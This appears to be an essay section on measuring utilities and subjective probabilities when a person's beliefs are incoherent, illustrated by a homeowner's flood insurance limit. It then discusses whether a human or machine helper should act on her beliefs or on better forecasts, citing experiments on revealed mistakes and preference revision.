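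Ahn and Ergin prove that preferences determine the utilities in this theory too, again apart from the choice of zero and unit. The weights are harder to determine, because the lists have to share an entry. A researcher who first describes the year as "flood or dry" and then as "river flood, rain flood or dry" can compare the weight of a flood with that of a river flood, since both lists contain a dry year. If the second list also splits the dry year into "drought" and "normal", the two lists have no entry in common and the comparison fails.

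People's estimates seem to depend less on how the possibilities are listed when they know the subject. Ahn and Ergin cite an experiment in which Fox and Clemen asked business students at Duke to estimate the chances of various salary ranges. The students' estimates for Harvard law graduates changed a lot with how finely the ranges were divided, but those for graduates of their own programme changed much less. A homeowner who has lived through several floods might therefore price the two policies almost equally.

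The researcher also has to control the description, which is difficult because once an insurer has mentioned blocked drains, the homeowner can't go back to not having thought of them. Safonov (2023), in *Framing and Ambiguity*, raises the harder case in which nobody can observe how the person framed the choice. Anyone working from an insurer's sales records usually faces this problem.

### Making the weight cancel

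A researcher who wants only the dollar value of L could remove the uncertainty by asking the respondent the most she would pay to stop a flood that will otherwise happen tonight. If she says $1,500, that is L, and her $330 limit shows that she gave a flood a weight of 0.22 when pricing the insurance. But the question is hypothetical, and it doesn't show whether a second $500 of harm is as bad to her as the first, which the formula p × L requires.

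A researcher can test it with the trade-off method, which Wakker and Deneffe introduced in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (1996). Suppose the homeowner faces one of two bills, depending on who wins a local election.

| | If candidate A wins | If candidate B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | Bill of $500 | Bill of $300 |
| Option 2 | Bill of X | Bill of $100 |

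The researcher raises X until she is indifferent, say at $800. Then the researcher replaces the $500 with $800 and asks again, and this time she is indifferent when X is $1,130. Let w be the weight she gives to a win for candidate A, and h(x) the harm to her of a bill of x dollars. Her first answer means that

w × h(500) + (1 − w) × h(300) = w × h(800) + (1 − w) × h(100)

which we can rearrange as

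w × [h(800) − h(500)] = (1 − w) × [h(300) − h(100)]

Her second answer gives

w × [h(1,130) − h(800)] = (1 − w) × [h(300) − h(100)]

The right-hand sides are the same, so the left-hand sides are equal, and dividing by w leaves

h(1,130) − h(800) = h(800) − h(500)

Going from $800 to $1,130 is as bad for her as going from $500 to $800. If her next answer is $1,500, the three equally bad increases are $300, $330 and $370, so each additional dollar harms her slightly less.

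The researcher never learns w, which only has to be above zero and the same in every question. Under Choquet expected utility, w stays the same if candidate A's victory always brings the larger bill, and under partition-dependent expected utility, if the wording does not change. Wakker and Deneffe point out that the uncertainty can even be verbal. A person can compare options in which one outcome will "probably" happen, as long as "probably" carries the same weight each time.

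### What the trade-off method has found

Wakker and Deneffe asked 54 students and medical residents to imagine that they had one of two diseases, without knowing which, and to choose between operations that would give them different numbers of years to live. Starting from 6 years, the steps that the 41 participants with usable answers valued equally ended, on average, at 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. Each step was longer than the last, which means that later years were worth less to them than earlier ones.

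Twenty people also answered a standard question that uses known odds. They said what chance of the longest survival, with 6 years otherwise, would be as good as a certain 11.3 years (or whatever their own first step was). Their trade-off answers implied 25%, but the average reply was 53.5%. In a similar experiment with money, the average was 35.8%. Wakker and Deneffe attribute the gap to distorted probabilities and the special appeal of certainty, both of which affect the standard question. That is plausible, but nobody knows these people's true utilities, so the disagreement doesn't prove which method is right.

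A closer test is whether measured utilities stay the same when the weights change. In *Source-Dependence of Utility and Loss Aversion*, Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013) used an extended trade-off method to measure the utilities of 75 students in Rotterdam twice, once with a box of five red and five black balls and once with ten balls in an unknown mixture. They couldn't reject the hypothesis that the utilities were the same. This supports theories in which unknown odds affect only the weights, although a sample this size could miss a small difference.

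Bleichrodt and Pinto, in *A Parameter-Free Elicitation of the Probability Weighting Function in Medical Decision Analysis* (2000), went on to measure the weights themselves. They interviewed 51 students twice, two weeks apart, and the answers changed by only a third of a year on average. Using the utilities from the trade-off method, they found that the median student gave a known 10% chance a weight of 0.22 to 0.25, and a known 90% chance a weight of about 0.7. So a weight is not the same thing as a belief. The homeowner might accept the local records, which put the chance of a flood at 0.11, and still give it a weight of 0.22 when she buys insurance. (The students were choosing between years of life, and weights for money may differ.)

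Errors build up because each answer becomes part of the next question. If the errors are independent and equally large, Wakker and Deneffe expect the error in the ninth value to be about three times that in the first. Blavatskyy (2006), in *Error Propagation in the Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, calculates that the middle of the chain is the least certain. The two results are compatible because Wakker and Deneffe are describing the amounts people name, while Blavatskyy is describing the utilities inferred from them after the researcher has fixed the two ends at 0 and 1.

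In Blavatskyy's formula, the error is also inversely proportional to the event's weight. A bet on an evenly matched election would therefore have less than half the error of a bet on a flood with a weight of 0.22. When Bleichrodt and Pinto simulated 5% errors in people's answers, the group's average weights changed by only about 0.01 or less. A researcher studying one homeowner can take little reassurance from this result, because there is no group to average over.

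In Wakker and Deneffe's experiments, 16 of 81 people added the same amount at every step. Someone who values every dollar or year equally would answer this way, but so might someone taking a shortcut to finish the questionnaire.

### Matching a flood with a lottery

A researcher can measure the weights by offering the homeowner a choice between two tickets, one that pays $100 if there is a flood and one that pays $100 with a known chance. The researcher varies that chance until the homeowner is indifferent between the tickets, and the chance at that point is her matching probability. Her attitude to risk does not affect it because both tickets offer the same prize. The matching probability equals her belief if she maximises expected utility, but is lower if she dislikes unknown odds.

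Matching takes many choices, so experimenters often ask for a probability directly and pay for accuracy. Suppose someone who reports a flood probability of r earns $100 × (1 − (1 − r)²) if there is a flood and $100 × (1 − r²) in a dry year. This is a proper scoring rule, so someone who cares only about average winnings should report her belief. Someone who dislikes risk should move her report towards 0.5, which brings the two payments closer together. If her utility is the square root of her winnings and she believes the probability of a flood is 0.22, her best report is 0.28.

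In 2009 Offerman and colleagues proposed a correction for this. The researcher also asks the respondent for reports about events with known chances, such as spins of a wheel. If the respondent reports 0.28 for an event whose chance is 0.22, the researcher also treats her report of 0.28 for a flood as 0.22.

This kind of caution can also make coherent beliefs look subadditive. If the homeowner had square-root utility and had given her three answers under this payment scheme, the correction would change 0.12, 0.18 and 0.22 to about 0.061, 0.113 and 0.153. The parts would then exceed the whole by 0.02 instead of 0.08. But her interviewer didn't pay for accuracy, so this can't be why her answers conflict.

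The wheel has known odds, so any dislike of unknown odds remains after the correction. Baillon and colleagues published a method in 2018 that separates this attitude from belief. It uses three events that together cover every possibility, and measures a matching probability for each event and each pair of events.

| Event | Matching probability | Pair of events | Matching probability |
|---|---|---|---|
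| River flood | 0.12 | River or rain flood | 0.22 |
| Rain flood | 0.18 | River flood or dry year | 0.78 |
| Dry year | 0.74 | Rain flood or dry year | 0.84 |

Any coherent beliefs must average 1/3 for the single events and 2/3 for the pairs. Her matching probabilities average 0.347 and 0.613. The gap between these averages is 0.267 instead of 0.333, so she responds to differences in likelihood at 80% of full strength. The two averages add up to 0.96 instead of 1, which indicates a mild dislike of unknown odds.

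If we also assume a straight-line relationship, her matching probabilities are 0.08 + 0.8 × belief. Her beliefs are then 0.05 for a river flood, 0.125 for a rain flood and 0.175 for any flood, which are coherent. This calculation resembles the correction from Costello and Watts's noise model but doesn't require the answers for an event and its opposite to add up to 1.

She set her limit with a weight, so L is $330 divided by that weight, not by this belief. If she takes known odds at face value, the weight is 0.26 and L is $1,269, as in the Choquet example; dividing by the belief would give $1,886. The $1,269 figure assumes that weights from bets she might win also apply to harm she might suffer. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite evidence that attitudes to unknown odds differ between gains and losses, so it would be safer to ask about losses.

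### Does the weight depend on the prize?

These methods assume that a person gives a flood the same weight whether $10 or $1,000 depends on it. Ronayne, Veneziani and Zame (2022) tested this assumption in *Do Decision Makers Have Subjective Probabilities?* with 1,441 Americans recruited online. Participants chose between boxes of 20 red and yellow balls, where drawing a red ball won a prize. One box showed only ten of its balls, 3 red and 7 yellow. Seven open boxes showed all 20 balls, with 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 14 red. Participants compared the half-hidden box with each open box for prizes of $1, $5 and $20. Someone who assigns the half-hidden box one fixed probability of winning should switch to the open boxes at the same number of red balls for every prize.

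| Participants | Number | Share whose switching point changed with the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the main version | 1,200 | 67% |
| Those who took at least 30 seconds and made no plainly irrational choices | 664 | 47% |
| Those who also answered every comprehension and probability question correctly | 356 | 49% |
| Workers with a record of good performance, after the basic checks | 116 | 47% |
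| Similar workers who saw the three prizes together for each pair of boxes | 109 | 30% |

Ronayne and colleagues conclude that about half of people don't have subjective probabilities. Choquet expected utility can't explain the results, because it also predicts one switching point. Theories in which people consider a range of probabilities and mix the best and worst cases in fixed proportions fail for the same reason. The smooth ambiguity model can fit any pattern, so it doesn't explain this one. Partition-dependent expected utility can't explain the results either, since the boxes were described the same way for every prize.

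The conclusion may be too strong, because the design makes ties between boxes likely. If a participant assumes the hidden balls are like the visible ones, the half-hidden box has 6 red balls, as many as one of the open boxes. If she assumes half the hidden balls are red, it has 8, which also matches an open box. A person who faces a tie and picks at random for each prize will have different switching points three times in four. Switching points rose with the prize about as often as they fell, as they would if people picked at random.

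Ronayne and colleagues argue that mistakes can't explain the results, since participants could review and change all their choices. But nobody has a reason to change a choice between two equally good boxes. The experiment didn't repeat any choices at the same prize, so we don't know how often answers change by chance.

Both explanations make the homeowner's preferences harder to measure. If the stakes really change the weight, w no longer cancels in the trade-off method, where the bills rise from $500 to $1,500. If the changes come from ties, her matching probability is only approximate, and so is any value of L based on it. A researcher should at least ask her about several prizes and repeat one of the questions.

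### Which contradictions do the theories allow?

| What the person does | Choquet expected utility | Partition-dependent expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Gives two kinds of flood a larger total than any flood | Allowed | Allowed |
| Rates a flood with a power cut above a flood | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Pays more for the same cover when the policy lists the causes | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Prefers known odds, whichever colour wins | Allowed | Not allowed |
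| Gives an event a different weight for a different prize | Not allowed | Not allowed |

There is evidence for each of these kinds of behaviour, but neither theory covers them all. Neither includes random error, so a researcher has to add it. If the homeowner pays more for separate river and rain cover, partition-dependent expected utility seems the better starting point. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite experiments in which splitting an event into parts changed people's choices as well as their judgements.

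The methods also require patience. In the trade-off method, a person has to compare two uncertain options at a time and name the exact amount that makes them equally attractive. Wakker and Deneffe dropped 13 of the 54 people in their study of life years, some because they broke the rule that more years are better. In the online experiment, 458 of 1,200 participants chose a box that was certain to have fewer red balls at least once. People who give incoherent probabilities may be especially likely to fail such checks, though neither study examined this.

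Paying people for their answers would encourage care, but in a chain of questions about winnings it would also reward exaggeration, because a large early answer improves the later options. Researchers also have to ask the questions themselves, because they can seldom apply the trade-off method to records of past purchases, which rarely come in linked pairs that depend on the same event.

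## Whose beliefs should be used when acting on the inferred preferences?

Suppose a helper, human or machine, looks after the homeowner's house and has better flood forecasts than she does. The helper puts the chance of a flood this year at 0.10 and could spend $140 of her money on a barrier that would keep any flood out. The barrier is then worth 0.10 × L, where L is the harm a flood would do her, so it is worth buying only if L is more than $1,400. Some of the estimates of L in earlier sections are above that figure and others are below it. If the helper used the homeowner's own beliefs instead, the barrier would be well worth $140.

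### Her beliefs, corrected beliefs or the helper's own

She would pay up to $330 for full insurance, and a barrier that stops every flood protects her just as well. If the helper uses the same probability to infer L and to value the barrier, the barrier is worth $330 whatever that probability is, because the helper divides $330 by it to get L and then multiplies L by it to value the barrier.

| Probability assumed to lie behind her $330 limit | L | Barrier's value at that probability | Barrier's value at the helper's 0.10 | Buy at $140 on the helper's forecast? |
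|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, the sum of her answers for river and rain | $1,100 | $330 | $110 | No |
| 0.247, her answers adjusted until they agree | $1,338 | $330 | $134 | No |
| 0.22, her answer for any flood | $1,500 | $330 | $150 | Yes |
| 0.167, her answers corrected for noise | $1,980 | $330 | $198 | Yes |

So a helper who acts on her beliefs, or on any corrected version of them that also explains her limit, doesn't need to know L. L matters only when the helper acts on a different probability from the one she used.

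There is a good reason to do that. If L is $1,100 and the forecast is right, buying such a barrier every year would cost her $140 a year to prevent an average of $110 of harm, however likely she thinks floods are. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* raises the same question about a person who wants to smoke only because they wrongly believe it is almost harmless. It doesn't settle whether an AI system should help them smoke or help them do what they would want if they knew the risk. The barrier seems an easier case, because she wants it only to keep her house dry, not because she would enjoy owning it.

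Her beliefs can still matter to the result. If she would lie awake all winter without a barrier, her worry is a real harm that depends on her beliefs, not on the forecast. If the barrier would spare her $40 of worry, it is worth $150 even if L is $1,100. She may also know things about her house that the forecast leaves out, such as a drain that backs up, and the helper should consider these before settling on 0.10. Even a small change in this probability would matter, since the barrier is worth buying at 0.11, the figure in the local records, if L is above $1,273, and at 0.09 only if L is above $1,556.

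### Deciding without knowing L

*Value Learning for Irrational Toy Models*, a blog post by orthonormal (2017), proposes a minimum standard for a machine that learns values. The post, presented as a half-formed idea, uses the example of a person with three separate rankings of outcomes, who follows any two that agree and otherwise acts at random. If one outcome beats another on all three rankings, the machine shouldn't bring about the worse one when it could have brought about the better. Applied to the four estimates of L, this standard means the helper should buy the barrier at any price below $110 and refuse it at any price above $198, but it doesn't determine what the helper should do at $140.

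Minimising the largest regret does give a decision. Regret is how much worse off the homeowner is, on the helper's forecast, than under the best decision for her true L. With the earlier range for L of $1,222 to $1,650, the barrier is worth between $122 and $165. Buying it could waste up to about $18, and not buying it could cost her up to $25, so the helper should buy it.

This rule requires no probabilities for the values of L, but it depends entirely on the ends of the range. In a decision like this one, it leads to the same choice as assuming that L is halfway between them.

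| Range for L | Largest regret from buying | Largest regret from not buying | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,222 to $1,650 (coherent beliefs, answers within 5 points) | $18 | $25 | Buy |
| $1,222 to $1,941 (she used her any-flood answer, within 5 points) | $18 | $54 | Buy |
| $825 to $1,941 (she used that answer or added the parts) | $58 | $54 | Don't buy |
| $1,100 to $1,500 (her answers taken literally) | $30 | $10 | Don't buy |

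The first decision is also close, because the rule would switch to rejecting the barrier at $144. A helper who relies on the rule has to defend the range as carefully as a researcher would defend a single estimate.

### Respecting choices or recovering aims

When people choose inconsistently, economists disagree about whether to judge their welfare by their choices alone. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, prefer to do so. They count one option as better than another for a person if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choices conflict, they accept that the two options can't be ranked.

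They separate the thing chosen from the conditions of choosing, such as the wording or the default option. A car's colour is part of the car because it stays the same whoever picks the car, whereas an insurance policy's name affects the homeowner only while she is choosing. Suppose she would pay $330 for "flood cover" but $450 for the same protection sold as "river and rain cover". At any price below $330 she buys under both names, so having the cover is better for her than keeping the money. Above $450 she refuses under both. Between the two prices, her choices conflict and give the helper no guidance. By this standard, an equally good barrier is clearly worth $140.

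That conclusion relies on choices she made while, in the helper's view, she was overestimating the risk. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to set aside some choices, such as those made in confusing or manipulative conditions, but they want a rigorous justification. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) examine what could justify it in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*. The clearest justification is evidence that the person misunderstood her options or their consequences. They consider it worse to set aside a sound choice than to miss a mistaken one, partly because governments may use such evidence to overrule people.

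The homeowner's contradiction doesn't prove that she used a wrong number to set her limit, and the gap between 0.22 and 0.10 doesn't prove that she made a mistake. Bernheim and colleagues call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information and perfect reasoning would choose differently. The homeowner may never have seen the forecasts. If so, the helper has information she lacked but hasn't shown that she made an error.

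Asking how sure she is wouldn't settle the matter. In experiments on choices between lotteries, Bernheim and colleagues found that people who reported low confidence often meant that the lottery might turn out badly, or that they liked both options about equally. Testing whether people understood the options was more reliable, but it missed many choices that were objectively wrong.

Setting aside her $330 limit would also discard the main evidence about L. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, propose keeping such choices and working out the mistake behind them. They start with bets that show what a person believes, compare those beliefs with the true probabilities, and look for a theory of the mistake that also explains the person's other choices.

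The main example is someone who has just seen a fair coin land heads six times. She bets on tails even when the bet on heads offers a better chance of the same prize, and after six tails she does the reverse. She could have a strange taste for betting on change, but it is much more plausible that she thinks the other side is "due". Now suppose that after six heads she asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. We can infer that she prefers blueberries, because she has assigned them to the outcome she thinks more likely, but we could not infer this without a theory of her mistake.

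Bernheim and Rangel object that such theories are hard to justify, and that choices deserve respect in themselves, not as signs of something else. Köszegi and Rabin reply that even the standard approach needs assumptions that no choice can test. Someone who always picks cake over a painful death might in principle be happier with death if somebody else imposed it on her. Her choices can't rule this out, because she makes them only in situations where she has a choice. The example is absurd, but every helper assumes that a person ranks the options the same way when somebody else decides.

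The homeowner's aim is harder to recover than the gambler's. The probability of a flood can only be forecast, while a coin's is known, and money may be worth more to her after a flood, which would distort her bets. The gambler's beliefs are false but coherent, since 0.55 for tails and 0.45 for heads sum to 1. The homeowner's probabilities conflict, so extending the method to her requires a theory of which one she uses when. The helper should buy if she used 0.22 to set her limit, but not if she added the parts. I would not overrule her on an untested guess about which theory is right, but the method is the better one once there is evidence for either.

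### When a false belief costs something

Students choosing what to study illustrate how to separate a person's beliefs from the facts. *What Jobs Come to Mind?* (Conlon and Patel, 2023) compares the careers that American first-year students expected with the jobs that graduates actually had. Among prospective art students, 65% expected to become artists, but only 17% of art graduates were working as artists. In journalism and communications, 42% of prospective students expected to become writers or journalists, but only 4% of graduates were. Students at Ohio State University made similar errors when estimating other people's outcomes, so overconfidence about themselves can't be the whole explanation. On average, they overestimated the share of artists among art graduates by 36 percentage points, for an average estimate of about 53%.

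Suppose a student values a career as an artist at 100, the job she would otherwise get with an art degree at 20, and the job she would get with a business degree at 50. If she believes an art degree gives her a 0.53 chance of becoming an artist, the degree is worth 0.53 × 100 + 0.47 × 20, or about 62, and she chooses it. If her chance is really 0.17, the art degree is worth about 34 and the business degree would have been better. But if the other job she could get with an art degree were worth 45 to her, the art degree would be worth about 54 even at 0.17, and her false belief would do no harm.

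The same point follows from Conlon and Patel's model. Students who exaggerate their chance of entering a major's typical career lose the most when that career is rare and the alternatives pay badly, as in fine arts or psychology. They lose little in nursing, where the typical career is common.

An adviser needs both probabilities. To infer what the student wants, the adviser should use 0.53, which implies that she values being an artist at 77 or more. An adviser who assumed she knew the true figure would infer at least 196 and might urge her towards art. To recommend a degree, the adviser should use the best estimate of her own chances. (These beliefs are false, and the study didn't test whether they were incoherent.)

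Conlon and Patel gave students the true figures on graduates' careers and left the decision to them. Among students who were considering a risky major and had overestimated how many of its graduates enter its typical career, intentions shifted away from the major by about seven percentage points. Students largely discounted the figures when they judged their own prospects. Some may have been stubborn, but others may have known something about their own talent that wasn't reflected in the averages.

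### What people do when they see their own contradictions

A helper could also show the homeowner that her answers conflict and let her decide what to change. The best evidence on how people respond to this comes from choices between lotteries with known odds, so applying it to contradictory beliefs requires extrapolation.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people which rules they wanted used to make choices for them. One rule was that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should get A over C. About 85% wanted each of the six standard rules, while only about 10% wanted the opposite rules. The participants then chose between lotteries, and those who had wanted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants each conflict between their choices and a rule they had wanted, and let them change the choices, give up the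 rule, do both or do neither.

A later online experiment with 500 people tested only the independence rule. Under this rule, someone who prefers A to B must also prefer a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C with the same odds.

| Conflicts with | Changed choices to fit the rule | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules, laboratory (468 conflicts) | 47% | 13% | 37% |
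| Their opposites, laboratory (124 conflicts) | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online (471 conflicts) | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Its opposite, online (216 conflicts) | 31% | 22% | 41% |

The laboratory results suggest that many violations were mistakes by people's own standards. The online results support this less strongly, because people revised their choices to fit a senseless rule as often as a sensible one. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this to noisier answers online. Whatever the cause, a helper can't assume that a revision shows what someone really wants.

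Arguments don't always persuade people either. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked 29 people to make imaginary choices that tested a closely related rule, gave them arguments against what they had chosen, and asked them to choose again. Breaking the rule was still the most common pattern. The group was small, but the result is a reason not to assume that every violation is a mistake people would want to correct.

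### Does a revised answer reveal a preference or make one?

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, come closest to testing this. They asked Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, then showed them pairs of their choices and let them change either, both or neither. The 237 students who came to two sessions revised inconsistent pairs 46.0% of the time but consistent pairs only 1.9% of the time, so they weren't changing their answers just because they were asked. Over the two sessions, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible.

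When students explained their revisions, 45.7% of the explanations were that they had made a mistake at first, and 38.4% were that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take the second explanation to mean that the students had come to understand their preferences better, but taken literally, it means that the interview changed their preferences.

Students' final choices agreed across the two sessions 72.2% of the time, compared with 68.1% for their initial choices. This is evidence that students did not remove contradictions arbitrarily, because arbitrary revision should not have raised agreement. But the rise is small, and a new preference that lasted a few weeks would also have produced it.

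The distinction matters more to a researcher, who needs to know the preference that led to the $330 limit, than to a helper. A helper buying a barrier for next winter can reasonably act on a preference the homeowner formed this morning, as long as she formed it freely and is likely to keep it.

### Paternalism and influence

A helper who refuses to buy the barrier because L is probably $1,100 is overruling the homeowner, who would gladly pay $140. Köszegi and Rabin answer the charge of paternalism by pointing out that their method uses the person's own goals, inferred from her behaviour, and not the analyst's. This is a fair reply when the theory of her mistake is well supported, but here the helper would be relying on a forecast she hasn't accepted and a guess about how she set her limit. If either is wrong, the helper is imposing a preference that isn't hers.

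Telling her about the forecast first is better. If she still wants the barrier, buying it costs her at most $30 more than it is worth, even if L is $1,100. A helper would need a stronger reason to spend her money on something she had refused, since she could buy it later if the forecast convinced her.

A helper can also steer her through the information it gives and the questions it asks. A helper who wanted to sell barriers could ask about the river and the drains separately, and one who wanted to save trouble could ask only about "a flood". In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices to fit the independence rule 36% of the time and gave up the rule 17% of the time. For people with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. Deference is one of several possible explanations for the difference,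 but if it contributes, the people easiest to influence will look the most consistent afterwards.

The experiments suggest some safeguards. The helper can let her change any answer or none, describe the risk in more than one way, and sometimes ask her to reconsider answers that already agree. If she changes those as readily as answers that conflict, she is probably revising because she was asked to reconsider.

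### When to ask before acting

Further questions are worth asking when the answers could improve the decision enough to justify the effort. Suppose the helper thinks L is equally likely to be $1,100 or $1,500. The barrier is then worth $130 on average, so without more information the helper should decide against it. Learning L would gain her $10 if L is $1,500 and nothing if it is $1,100, so the answer is worth $5 on average. That might justify asking one question, but not many.

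For the $1,300 pumps that would stop an otherwise certain flood, however, the same uncertainty makes buying and not buying equally good on average. Knowing L would gain her $200 half the time, so it is worth $100.

The most useful question is again what she would pay to stop a flood that was certain to happen tonight. The helper can multiply her answer by 0.10. This is better than asking what she would pay for the barrier if the chance were exactly 10%, because she may overweight a known 10%, as many people do. If the helper asks both questions and her second answer isn't 10% of her first, she doesn't treat a stated 10% as 0.10, and the helper should rely on the first answer when valuing the barrier.
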